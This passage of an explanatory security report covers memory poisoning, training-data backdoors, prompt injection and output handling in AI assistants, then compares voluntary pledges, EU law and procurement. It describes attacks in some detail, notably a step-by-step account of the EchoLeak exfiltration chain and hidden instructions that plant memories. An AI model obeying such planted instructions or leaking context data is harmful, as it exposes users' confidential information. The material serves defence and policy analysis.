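Access control can't protect the inbox, though. If the assistant searches old emails for answers, anyone who knows the company's email address can add a document to the store by sending a message. The producer can instead make the assistant answer questions about payments only from pages that the finance department controls. This would be less convenient for an employee whose answer is in a supplier's email.

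### Poisoned memories

Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next, and companies already try to influence those notes for profit. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one of these buttons sends the assistant a request that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts and don't show how often an assistant's later advice changed.

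The experimental evidence is also mixed. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that the inventors of an earlier attack claimed to plant false memories more than 95% of the time and to succeed more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely under idealised conditions. Filters had failed to stop that attack because the planted text looked harmless and plausible.

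*MemPoison* (2026) finds that checking notes before an assistant saves them is much less effective against anything more complicated than a directly false entry, such as an entry that has no effect until a certain context appears. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that assistants that readily save and retrieve notes do better on long tasks but are also easier to poison, and that defences against prompt injection cover only part of the problem. A producer could at least promise that the assistant will ask the user before saving any note while outside text is in its context, and that users can see and delete every note.

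### Testing for hidden triggers

Ordinary tests of a finished model don't reveal backdoors, so a producer has to know more about its data. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained scored an average of 58.5% on general ability after pre-training, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

Guessing the trigger is impractical if it is an arbitrary string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years. A close guess may not help either. When Souly and colleagues gave their poisoned models phrases that resembled the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally.

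An ordinary trigger is harder to notice in use but may be easier to find in a test. The file-path backdoor worked about as well on paths that weren't in the poisoned data, so someone who tested the agent on realistic paths from the targeted company could have set it off with enough attempts. The email assistant's producer could run it on a customer's old mail, with the customer's permission, and look for drafts that approve invoices the company had rejected. This could expose a backdoor triggered by a supplier's name, but not one triggered by a string that doesn't appear in the old mail.

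Testers could also try to detect a backdoor without guessing its trigger. Souly and colleagues say that more research is needed on defences, including methods for detecting and drawing out backdoors in trained models. A producer can therefore promise to run such tests and publish what they covered, but a clean result does not prove that the model has no backdoor.

### Whether provenance is the right thing to promise

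The UK government and the NSA both make records of origin a main part of their advice on poisoning. The argument is that producers can keep such records now, auditors can inspect them, and they make it possible to trace and remove bad data after someone discovers it. Hu and colleagues agree that developers should treat the origin of pre-training data as part of an agent's security.

But the same researchers conclude that nobody can guarantee clean data from the web. They consider it more practical to control what the agent does, by isolating it, limiting its privileges and checking risky commands before they run. On this view, a promise about provenance may reassure customers without protecting them, because a complete list of 260 million documents doesn't show which 250 are malicious.

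The sceptics are right that a developer can't promise its pre-training data are clean, though it can promise to keep records, filter by source and respond when someone reports poisoned data. Their argument is much weaker for fine-tuning data and company files, because the producer or the customer decides what goes in. Controls on actions could stop a poisoned agent from running a stranger's script, but they wouldn't correct a false account number in an answer that an employee then uses to make a payment.

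Whether a producer can vouch for its pre-training data depends partly on how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a harmful backdoor that survives a large commercial model's later training. An attacker who needs hundreds of thousands has to run a campaign big enough to leave patterns that records of the documents' origin could reveal. If a few hundred will do, even an excellent filter may let through enough of them to plant the backdoor. Hu and colleagues tested models too small to settle how many are needed.

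A trial could directly measure how useful the records are. Independent testers would post harmless marked documents on sites they control, wait for developers to collect them, and count how many reached the training data of developers who filter by source and developers who don't. The testers would then reveal one document and see whether each developer could use its records to find the rest. A second trial could give detection teams an unlabeled mix of clean and backdoored models. If the teams could reliably tell them apart with few false alarms, a producer could vouch for its model without vouching for every page in the training data.

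## Whether ordinary secure coding is enough for model outputs

A producer who can't vouch for a model can still control what its own program does with the model's reply. If the browser displays markup in the reply as plain characters, it doesn't matter whether a stranger's email or a poisoned training example led the model to write it. OWASP advises producers to treat the model "as any other user", which in web security means checking everything it sends. Of the three problems, improper output handling is therefore the best suited to the older secure-by-design method of removing a whole class of flaw.

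### Why the older defences still work

Parameterised queries and output encoding both rely on a component that can separate two kinds of input. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing for AI agents, explains that a database can distinguish commands from values and a browser can distinguish markup from text. So although the model can't separate instructions from data in its input, the database or browser that receives its output can.

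The OWASP AI Exchange sorts its controls in the same way. It lists encoding model output among the conventional controls that apply to any IT system, and validating prompts and separating untrusted input among the new ones. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language models revive old web flaws. It traces improper output handling to two ordinary weaknesses, missing encoding and the unsafe loading of stored program objects. The three problems it lists as unresolved are hostile instructions in natural language, the security of autonomous agents, and monitoring after release.

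They also note, as a reason for doubt, that earlier surveys of web security generally assume software processes input deterministically and has clear trust boundaries, which isn't true of a product that contains a language model. This makes flaws harder to find, because the same question may produce harmless text 99 times and markup the hundredth. It matters much less for the defence, because an output encoder treats every reply the same way.

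### Web pages

The example below shows the flaw and its correction in Python, with a harmless reply.

```python
from html import escape

reply = "Dinner is at <b>seven</b>."

# Unsafe: the browser treats the tags as markup
page = "<p>" + reply + "</p>"

# Corrected: the browser shows the tags as text
page = "<p>" + escape(reply) + "</p>"
```

With the unsafe line, the employee sees the word "seven" in bold. Bold type is harmless, but the browser would also process a script in the same position. The `escape` function replaces each angle bracket with a code that the browser displays as an angle bracket. With the corrected line, the employee sees the tags themselves, and nothing in the reply can become markup.

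The encoding has to suit where the text will go. If the program uses the reply as the address of a link, escaping angle brackets isn't enough, because some addresses run a script when a person clicks them. The program should also reject anything except ordinary web addresses.

Many producers want replies with headings and lists, so they can't escape all markup. For products that must let some markup through, MITRE recommends an "extremely strict allowlist" and a check that the result has the expected structure. The email assistant could allow bold text and bullet points and discard all other markup. OWASP also recommends a content security policy, a set of rules that a site sends with each page to limit which scripts the browser runs and where it loads content from. This may stop a script that got past the encoding.

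### Databases, shells and code interpreters

If the assistant searches an orders database for a surname that the model found in an email, an ordinary parameterised query works unchanged.

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. The assistant might use one to convert attachments to PDF, with the model choosing a name for each new file. If the assistant's code joins the converter's command and the file name into one line of text, the shell can run whatever follows a semicolon in the name as a second command. The programmer can avoid this by starting the converter without a shell and passing the name as a separate argument. The converter might still interpret a name that begins with a hyphen as an option, so the code should also restrict which characters a name can contain.

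Some products also run code written by the model. Coralogix's *LLMs Insecure Output Handling Best Practices and Prevention* discusses Vanna.AI, a tool for asking questions about a database in plain language. The tool passed model-written code to Python's `exec` function, which runs whatever code it receives, so someone who could influence the model could run their own code (CVE-2024-5565). The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* tells producers never to send output to such functions automatically.

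Often the product doesn't need generated code. To draw a chart, for example, a model could pick a chart type and two columns from fixed lists, and ordinary code could draw it. When a product does need generated code, the standard defence is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, no passwords and no files beyond those the task requires.

### Links, images and EchoLeak

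A reply can leak data without running any code, as in the contractor's attack, where the model wrote part of a file into an image's address. A link can do the same if the employee clicks on it. The simplest defence is to display no outside images. A producer who needs them can allow images only from a short list of servers, enforced with a content security policy.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that such a leak can happen despite these defences. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, reported it to Microsoft and published an account in June 2025.

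1. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions read as if they were for the employee, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let them through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents and put them all into the model's context.
3. The model followed the email's instructions, took confidential information from its context and wrote it into the address of an image.
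4. Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but missed a less common way of writing them. The page's security policy allowed images only from approved domains, but these included a Microsoft service that would pass a request on to an outside address.
5. The browser requested the image as soon as the reply appeared, and the information left the company without a click.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Labs published. It wrote in its advisory that customers didn't need to do anything, and the company also said the flaw had affected none of them. Microsoft didn't explain in the advisory which of the gaps it had closed.

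The injection fooled the model at the third step, and nobody knows how to rule that out. But the information was still inside the company then, and Copilot was about to show it to an employee who had the right to see it. If the program had been unable to display outside images, the injection would have produced only a strange answer. The Frontier Model Forum discusses keeping three things apart: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. The producer can remove the third with ordinary code.

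A producer has to find the channel through which data can leave before closing it, and might overlook one if the assistant has no tool for sending mail. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, counts displaying outside images as external communication, so even a read-only assistant may have all three ingredients. Closing the image channel still leaves others open, such as a link that the employee clicks or a web search whose terms contain the data.

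EchoLeak also shows that standard defences can be applied incompletely. Microsoft filtered links and had a list of approved domains, but both defences had gaps. The link filter had the same weakness that CISA and the FBI saw in filters against SQL injection, because its designers had to anticipate every form an attacker could use. A page component that can't display images at all would be closer to a parameterised query.

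### Tools and less obvious destinations

When an agent uses a tool, its program usually turns the model's output into a structured request, such as the name of a calendar function with a date and a title. The program can check that the function exists, the date is valid and the title isn't too long. It should also check that the user is allowed to perform the requested action. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a general-purpose chatbot passes its reply unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. Checking the format alone wouldn't prevent this if "shut down" is a valid request. The extension should reject the request because an ordinary chatbot user isn't authorized to make it.

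If the receiving tool contains another language model, no encoding can make the text safe, because that model also has trouble separating instructions from data. The producer needs to treat this as another case of prompt injection and limit what the second model can do.

Developers can easily overlook other destinations for model output, such as the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* describes how language models can write control codes that a terminal carries out instead of displaying. MITRE warns that such codes can create fake prompts and, in some terminals, run code.

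| Destination | What can go wrong | Standard defence |
|---|---|---|
| File path | A file name from the model leads the program to a file outside the intended folder | Work out the full path and refuse anything outside that folder |
| Email template | Markup in the generated text becomes part of the message and helps a phishing attempt | Encode the text before inserting it |
| Terminal | Control codes clear the screen, hide activity or imitate a prompt | Remove or neutralise the codes before printing |

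### When a valid output does harm

These defences work well when the producer decides what the program will do and the model supplies only a name, a date or some text, but much less well when the model also chooses the action. OWASP gives the example of a product that lets people query a database in ordinary language. A user asks it to delete every table, and the model writes a correct SQL command that does so. A parameterised query can't help, because it only keeps values from being run as commands, and this product is designed to have the model write the whole command.

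The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against running model-written SQL directly. This is good advice for a producer with an alternative, but a company whose product answers free-form questions about data may not have one. It can instead connect to the database through a read-only account, so that any command to delete data fails. According to Respan, a typical cause of excessive agency is giving a feature that only needs to read data an account that can also change and delete it. Even a read-only account can expose everyone's salary if it has access to the payroll table, so the account should have no more access than the employee who asks the question.

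A sandbox is also limited, because it can stop generated code from harming the machine that runs it, but the code may still do harm elsewhere. Respan reports that the 2026 entry on improper output handling now covers insecure code from coding assistants. If an assistant writes a website that joins a surname to an SQL command, the website will be vulnerable even if the program that displays the code to a developer encodes every character correctly. Assistants also invent names for software packages. HackerDNA describes how attackers register such names in advance and publish malicious code under them, a practice called slopsquatting. Developers need to review and test generated code as they would a colleague's, and to install packages only from an approved list.

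Free text is even harder to check. Suppose a hostile email leads the assistant to draft a message accepting a much higher price from a genuine supplier. The address is correct, and the text contains no markup or formatting errors. Only someone who knows what the company has agreed can tell that the message shouldn't be sent. The producer has to rely instead on permissions and approval, for example by letting the assistant save drafts but requiring the employee to send them.

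Approval depends on sound code, as Amazon's August 2026 record of the consent bypass in its Strands Agents Tools shows. A person can't refuse a command that the program never shows them, so the program should ask for consent before running any command that needs approval. Nothing the model writes should be able to turn that step off.

Security specialists disagree about how far to rely on such controls. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access-management software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model isn't. He would spend less on protecting the model's inputs and more on limiting what it can reach. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with containing the damage but fears that companies will keep adding gates and approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it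 is new each time the agent runs. He prefers systems that notice failures quickly and adapt to prevent them from recurring.

Maccherone's approach suits mistakes that someone can undo, such as a wrong calendar entry. It doesn't suit mistakes like sending a confidential file to a stranger, who will already have the file by the time the system detects the failure. His argument also applies better to approving an agent's behaviour as a whole than to permissions on individual actions. A producer can predict that an assistant without permission to delete mail won't delete any, even if it can't predict everything the assistant will try to do with a mailbox.

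### Why the entry fell to tenth place

Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in OWASP's 2026 list, further than any other entry. The order came mostly from practitioners' votes. HackerDNA says that OWASP moved the entry because it is "well understood and directly fixable" with methods web developers already have. Voters may have considered how easy the flaw is to fix, but HackerDNA offers no evidence that they did. A flaw can also be easy to fix and still common, as SQL injection was for years.

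Better evidence would be a series of tests showing that fewer products run scripts from a model's reply than in 2024. Without such tests, the fall is only weak evidence that producers handle outputs better.

Another possibility is that databases undercount these flaws. OWASP gave this explanation for the low count of prompt injection, but output handling may be undercounted for a different reason. MITRE directs analysts to older weakness numbers for many such flaws, so a record of a script in a chatbot's reply may look like any other case of cross-site scripting, and someone collecting incidents that involve language models could miss it. However, Invicti names only prompt injection and misinformation as entries where the vote and the records sharply disagreed. Output handling probably ranked about as low in both, so missing records are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

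Some of the risk may also have moved to excessive agency, which rose in the same edition. According to Respan, OWASP defines excessive agency as a weakness that lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model misbehave. If the email assistant sends a confidential file because its program carried out a request without checking it, the event fits both this definition and improper output handling. A classifier that has to choose one label would count the event in one category and omit it from the other.

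Misfiled incidents alone probably can't account for a fall of five places, because incident records carried only a quarter of the weight. But the entries overlap for voters too. Someone worried about programs that trust a model's output might have voted for output handling in 2024 and for excessive agency in 2026, when the programs they had in mind were agents. This would fit Advait Patel's view that the entries ranked above output handling had become more urgent. It would also explain how output handling could fall while OWASP was widening the entry.

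The published accounts aren't enough to determine how much each explanation contributed. OWASP could help by publishing output handling's separate scores from the vote and the incident records, and by labelling a sample of incidents with every entry that fits. If output handling then ranked well above tenth in the incident data, overlap with other entries would explain much of its fall.

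## Whether voluntary commitments change what producers do

Any producer can neutralise markup in a model's replies with methods that web developers have long known. Whether it does so depends largely on its incentives, because few customers can see the difference until something goes wrong. CISA tried to change those incentives with its voluntary Secure by Design Pledge, while the European Union imposed legal duties.

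### The case CISA's staff made for a pledge

Six months after the launch, Jack Cable, a senior technical adviser who helped run the programme, defended it in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. He argued mainly that the pledge let companies make small improvements "at a greater speed than they've been able to do before", though he didn't expect them to transform themselves overnight.

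Cable also thought that companies learnt from one another. CISA held monthly meetings where about two signatories presented their work to around 150 people, under anonymity rules that let engineers speak frankly. He saw norms changing as a result. Some companies had begun to publish CVE records for flaws in cloud products even where the pledge didn't call for them, and he said Microsoft had committed to doing so for all of its own.

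That norm has already mattered for prompt injection, since Microsoft published a record for EchoLeak although the pledge's minimum didn't call for one.

Cable's third argument was public reporting. He didn't plan to remove companies that did nothing, because he wanted customers to see who had signed and then failed to follow through. CISA would set up a page of links to progress reports, and a company with nothing to show after a year would stand out. He also wanted a civil-society organisation to assess progress, so that CISA wouldn't be judging the companies it had recruited.

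Voluntary commitments depend on somebody caring about the results. Government Technology reported that CISA couldn't compel signatories to keep their promises and hoped the public would press them to do so. Easterly said that software "won't get safer until we demand it."

### Signatures and progress reports

The pledge had 68 signatories in May 2024 and 248 six months later. CISA's own list later reached 267. Bright Defense gave the total as 367 in July 2026, but that figure comes from the security company's blog and is exactly 100 higher than CISA's, so it may be a misreading. On either total, most of the growth came in the first six months.

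A signature is weak evidence about a product because CISA does not "enforce nor verify adherence". Progress reports are better evidence, but there have been few of them. At six months, before any company's deadline, Cable counted about 15 that were concrete and showed measurable progress. By mid-2025, the one-year deadline had passed for all of the first 68 signatories, and CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies. Even if all ten were among those 68, that is only about one in seven.

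The page was also incomplete. It didn't list Google, although Google's *7 ways we’re incorporating security by design into our products and services* had announced a white paper on the company's progress. This is a problem for Cable's plan, which depended on customers being able to see which suppliers had not reported progress. A customer who found no entry for a supplier couldn't tell whether the supplier had done nothing or CISA had not added the link.

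The page gave the titles of 15 posts and reports from six of the ten companies. Eight are about signing in with passkeys, multi-factor authentication or better passwords. Others concern audit logs, faster updates and classes of vulnerability. None mentions AI, prompt injection, poisoning or model outputs. The reports may cover more than their titles suggest, and Cloudflare's report on vulnerability classes could in principle cover any flaw. But the titles show what the companies chose to advertise, which was mostly work on passwords and accounts.

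Companies also had good reasons to start with multi-factor authentication. A producer can count the users who have switched it on and publish a rising percentage. There is no equally simple measure for prompt injection, and publishing an accurate figure might alarm customers.

### What would have happened without the pledge

Some of the reported progress began before anybody signed the 2024 pledge. In its white paper, Google said it would focus on what it had accomplished "over the past two decades" towards the pledge's seven goals. The pledge can't have caused work that predates it, however good that work may be.

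Microsoft's case is similar. It announced its Secure Future Initiative in 2023, before the pledge existed. *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the initiative's high-priority security work for 11 months. CIO Dive reports that Microsoft was close to completing five of the initiative's 28 objectives and had made significant progress on 11 more. About 92% of employee productivity accounts had phishing-resistant sign-in protection, but the pledge asks for more *customers* to use such protection.

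A fairer test would compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. Take the share of a company's CVE records that correctly state the root cause, which outsiders can observe. If $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the signatories' average shares before and after the pledge, and $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the averages for the other companies, a simple estimate of the pledge's effect is

$$(S_1 - S_0) - (N_1 - N_0).$$

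Suppose signatories went from 50% to 80% while non-signatories went from 50% to 70%. Signatories would probably have gained 20 of their 30 points anyway, so the estimated effect of signing is 10 points. This estimate could be too high, because a company already planning to improve has more reason to sign. Checking whether the two groups were improving at the same rate before May 2024 would help test for this.

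Cable said that CISA was collecting data on CVE records and disclosure policies and intended to publish it. Independent testers could also compare the AI assistants of signatories and non-signatories by sending a fixed reply containing a harmless script through each one every year and counting how many run the script.

CISA's later data on software flaws can't show whether voluntary commitments change what producers do. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes CISA's August 2026 review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. In CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, 41.5% of entries belong to types that have been among MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security concludes that years of voluntary pledges have "underdelivered" and complains that CISA doesn't explain why.

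That judgement may be right, but the data are a poor test of it. The catalogue includes flaws in products from companies that never signed the pledge, and in code written long before it. If a company removed SQL injection from its new products in 2025, customers would still be using its older ones for years.

### What became of CISA's programme

The pledge was a compromise from the start. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA originally wanted firmer commitments and that industry executives resisted them. Companies then complained that the agency was overstepping and trying to regulate software through a voluntary programme. Cable said that CISA had looked for ambitious goals that companies still felt comfortable committing to. Good results on such goals would therefore be weak evidence that companies would accept harder ones.

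Cable left at the end of the Biden administration. In March 2025 BSA, a software trade group, asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it didn't mention Secure by Design. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two advisers who still led the initiative, soon left too, under the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer. Bridget Bean, then CISA's acting director, said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve".

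In the August 2026 review, CISA still tells producers to eliminate whole classes of flaw and take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, but the pledge has become less prominent. On 26 October 2026 the agency released a ten-page strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, which concentrates on removing intruders from critical infrastructure. Neither Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026) nor ExecutiveGov (2026) mentions the pledge in its account of the strategy. Both report that CISA will issue "data-driven" guidance on software security and supply-chain transparency.

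The programme's future may depend on a review of CISA's core services, which the agency must begin within 60 days of the strategy's release. An implementation plan is due within 180 days and a progress report within a year. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* says that CISA will concentrate resources where a failure would do the most harm to public safety, the economy and national security. A general campaign to improve business software fits that priority less well than it fitted the earlier programme. CISA also has fewer people to run such a campaign, since cuts have affected roughly a third of its staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), which cites the news site Nextgov.

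CISA's role in AI security is uncertain too. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has named securing AI models as one of three areas where the agency will be active. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that public discussions of the administration's new task force have left CISA out.

Lord and Zabierek have continued outside government, launching the non-profit Software Safety Institute on 9 November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, presents it as a further step in the same work. Their emphasis has changed, however. Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, argue that the industry's incentives reward speed to market over customer safety. They plan to measure the state of software security,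 change market forces and policy incentives, and raise public expectations of software makers.

The institute's founders don't renounce the pledge, but it lacked measurement and incentives. They also want software makers to be accountable for the quality of vulnerability records when those records are created, and they have recommended this to NIST with a policy specialist. In their launch statement, they present AI as important mainly because it can find old defects quickly. They don't discuss attacks on AI products, so it is unclear whether the institute will take up prompt injection and poisoning.

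### What AI companies promised the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies accepted a separate set of eight voluntary commitments negotiated by the Biden White House. They include testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and letting outsiders report vulnerabilities. None is specifically about prompt injection, poisoning or output handling.

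In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because companies have commercial and security reasons to keep such protections quiet and the researchers could score only what they could see. But customers can't see undisclosed protections either, and a promise gives them little to rely on if nobody can observe whether it is kept. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify.

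The scores also can't show whether the commitments caused any of the behaviour. OpenAI might have tested its models and paid outsiders for finding flaws even if it had made no promise to the White House.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a new voluntary accord on AI. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor would supply some of the verification that the 2023 commitments lacked, if the companies let the auditor test products and publish the results.

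### The case for legal duties

Easterly's comparison with cars supports regulation at least as well as it supports a pledge. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, the year after Nader's book, and from 1968 federal rules, rather than customer demand, made all manufacturers install seat belts in new cars.

Some people expected voluntary commitments on software security to lead to legal duties. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described CISA's voluntary guidance as a preliminary step in the Biden administration's push to make software manufacturers liable for flaws. The strongest reason for a legal duty is that a pledge covers only companies willing to sign it. A producer that skips security work can reach the market sooner than one that does it, and a law that binds both removes that advantage.

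Two EU laws apply to attacks on AI products. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It calls for measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software in general and imposes security duties both before and after a sale.

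| | EU AI Act, Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Most hardware and software that companies sell in the EU, with the remote services it needs to work |
| Prompt injection | Not named, but the duty to resist outsiders' attacks fits indirect injection | Not named; no known exploitable vulnerabilities, a small attack surface |
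| Poisoning | Data and model poisoning both named | Not named in the requirements; a bill of materials for the product's main components |
| Output handling | Not named | An ordinary software flaw, so the general duties apply |
| Dates | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; the other main duties from 11 December 2027 |

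In July 2026, an amending law postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Neither law covers every product. Article 15 would cover the software in David C's example of a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the applicant, because software that evaluates job applicants is on the high-risk list. It normally wouldn't cover the email assistant, even if the assistant had access to every file in the company. The Cyber Resilience Act would cover the assistant if the producer sold it as a program to install. If customers only use it through a website, the Act may not apply either, because it usually covers remote services only as part of a product.

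The reporting duty could already be useful. A manufacturer that learns an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The authorities would then learn about attacks that now never reach a public database. If they published totals by type of attack, OWASP could better test its claim that good defences explain the low count for prompt injection.

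### A ban on known vulnerabilities and a flaw without a full repair

The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This is straightforward for SQL injection, because a producer that knows its search box passes text into an SQL command can repair it before the sale.

Prompt injection is harder because it isn't obvious what counts as the vulnerability. If it is the model's inability to separate instructions from data, every producer knows about it and nobody could sell an assistant that reads outside email, which the EU is unlikely to have intended. If it is one particular hostile text, the producer can block that text and sell the product the next day, although an attacker only has to reword the text to get around the block.

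A better test is what an attacker can accomplish with the whole product. The Act supports this test by defining an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions", and by tying its ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities to the manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks. If testers show that a stranger's email can make the assistant send a confidential file to an outside address, the product has a known exploitable vulnerability. The producer can remove it by closing the channel or narrowing the assistant's access, even if the model still follows the email's instructions.

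Even under this interpretation, the email could still distort a summary, and someone would have to decide whether that harm is serious enough to keep the product off the market. It probably isn't for a newsletter summary, but it might be for a tool that summarises test results for doctors. David C's advice that a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk would then have legal consequences.

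A strict ban on known vulnerabilities could also punish the testing that customers most need to see. A producer who hires adaptive attackers and finds that 5% of their attempts succeed knows about a vulnerability, while a competitor who runs only an old benchmark and finds no successful attacks can claim not to know of any. The Act reduces this problem by also requiring manufacturers to test their products regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Regulators could reduce it further by treating published attacks as known to every producer, so that a producer gains nothing by not testing for them. They would also need to treat a producer's published test results as evidence of care where the producer has limited what a successful attack can do.

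Regulators and courts haven't settled these questions, and a producer designing an assistant now can't wait for them. The safest course is to record in writing which harmful actions the assistant could take after a successful injection, and to use ordinary code to block the serious ones.

### Cost and immature methods

The obvious objection to legal duties is cost. Help Net Security points out that removing memory-safety flaws can mean rewriting large programs over several years. Microsoft can put thousands of engineers on security, while fixed costs such as paperwork take up a larger share of a six-person company's budget. A demanding legal duty might leave customers with fewer producers to choose from.

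Customers already bear the costs of insecure products, however, and those costs often add up to more than the producer would spend on a fix. Suppose the email assistant's producer needs ten working days to remove outside images from replies. If it doesn't do this, each of its 2,000 customers needs half a day to configure its own block, or 1,000 days in total, and some will never do it. A duty on the producer costs society much less here, even though the producer spends more.

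The answer is weaker for protections that make a product less useful. Xu and colleagues found that small models complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL. A law requiring such a design in every assistant would impose that loss even on customers whose assistants read only timetables. The duty should therefore depend on what the product can reach, and a risk assessment allows it to vary in this way.

A more serious objection is that a law could lock producers into immature methods. If a legislature had required in 2024 that every assistant use a filter that stopped 95% of the attacks in a published collection, producers would have bought filters, passed the test and treated their legal duty as done. After Nasr and colleagues showed how easily adaptive attackers get past such filters, the law would still have made producers spend money on the filters, and amending it might have taken years.

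Legislators can avoid this by requiring a result and leaving methods to technical standards, which are easier to revise. The EU did roughly that, but the approach has drawbacks. A duty to be "resilient" is as hard to test as the UK Code's duty to withstand adversarial attacks, and companies have to wait for the standards. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties largely because the supporting standards weren't ready. A pledge can take effect the day a company signs it, which partly supports Cable's argument about speed.

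The objection also doesn't apply equally to the three attacks. Output encoding and parameterised queries have been stable for decades, so a law could require them without freezing anything that needs to change. The same is true of narrow permissions and records of who supplied fine-tuning data. For filters, resistant models and tests for backdoors, a law could require producers to publish what they did and how well it worked without prescribing a method, so that researchers could keep improving these defences.

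### Buying as a middle course

Customers can make some promises binding without a new law by writing them into contracts. CISA encourages this in its August 2024 *Secure by Demand* guidance, which gives buyers questions to ask before a purchase. The questions reported by Help Net Security include which classes of vulnerability the supplier has eliminated, whether it provides a machine-readable bill of materials, and whether the basic price includes security logs.

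Bright Defense recommends using the list of signatories as a reason to ask questions, not as proof that a supplier's products are secure. A buyer can ask a signatory which products its promise covers and what has changed since it signed, and ask a non-signatory for equivalent evidence. This fixes one of the pledge's main weaknesses, because the supplier has to answer for the product being sold and can't point to progress on another one.

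A supplier that has done nothing about prompt injection could give good answers to all of CISA's questions, so buyers of AI products need to ask others. A company buying the email assistant could put the promises a producer is able to keep in the contract, such as limits on whom the assistant may write to and a block on outside images. It could also add a right to test the product before paying, a deadline for the producer to report poisoned data, and a requirement for new test results after every change of model.

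If the supplier breaks a term, the buyer can refuse to pay, cancel the contract or claim damages. The buyer can also change the terms at the next renewal, so the requirements aren't fixed for long.

Checking the answers takes skill, and the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and SAFECode, an industry group, have published a guide to doing it. The July update (CIS and SAFECode, 2026) added more material on AI, including security considerations for companies that build AI into applications. The guide lists the documents and other evidence that a producer's security work should produce, so that buyers can ask for them.

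Procurement depends on bargaining power. A ministry or a large bank can insist on its terms, while a small firm usually has to accept the supplier's. CISA acknowledges that consumers and small businesses still carry a disproportionate share of the security burden. But a large buyer can help them indirectly. If a government insists that replies never load outside images, the producer will probably remove the feature for everyone, because maintaining two versions of a page costs more than maintaining one. This works less well for terms that apply to a single customer, such as a right to test or a promise to give notice of poisoned data.

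Governments have more influence as buyers than a single contract suggests, especially when they buy together. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA has done market research for a possible $6 billion programme to centralise its purchases of cybersecurity tools and software licences. If a contract of that size included terms on prompt injection, poisoning and output handling, they would probably reach more products than another round of voluntary commitments, and the agency could refuse to buy from a supplier that didn't meet them.
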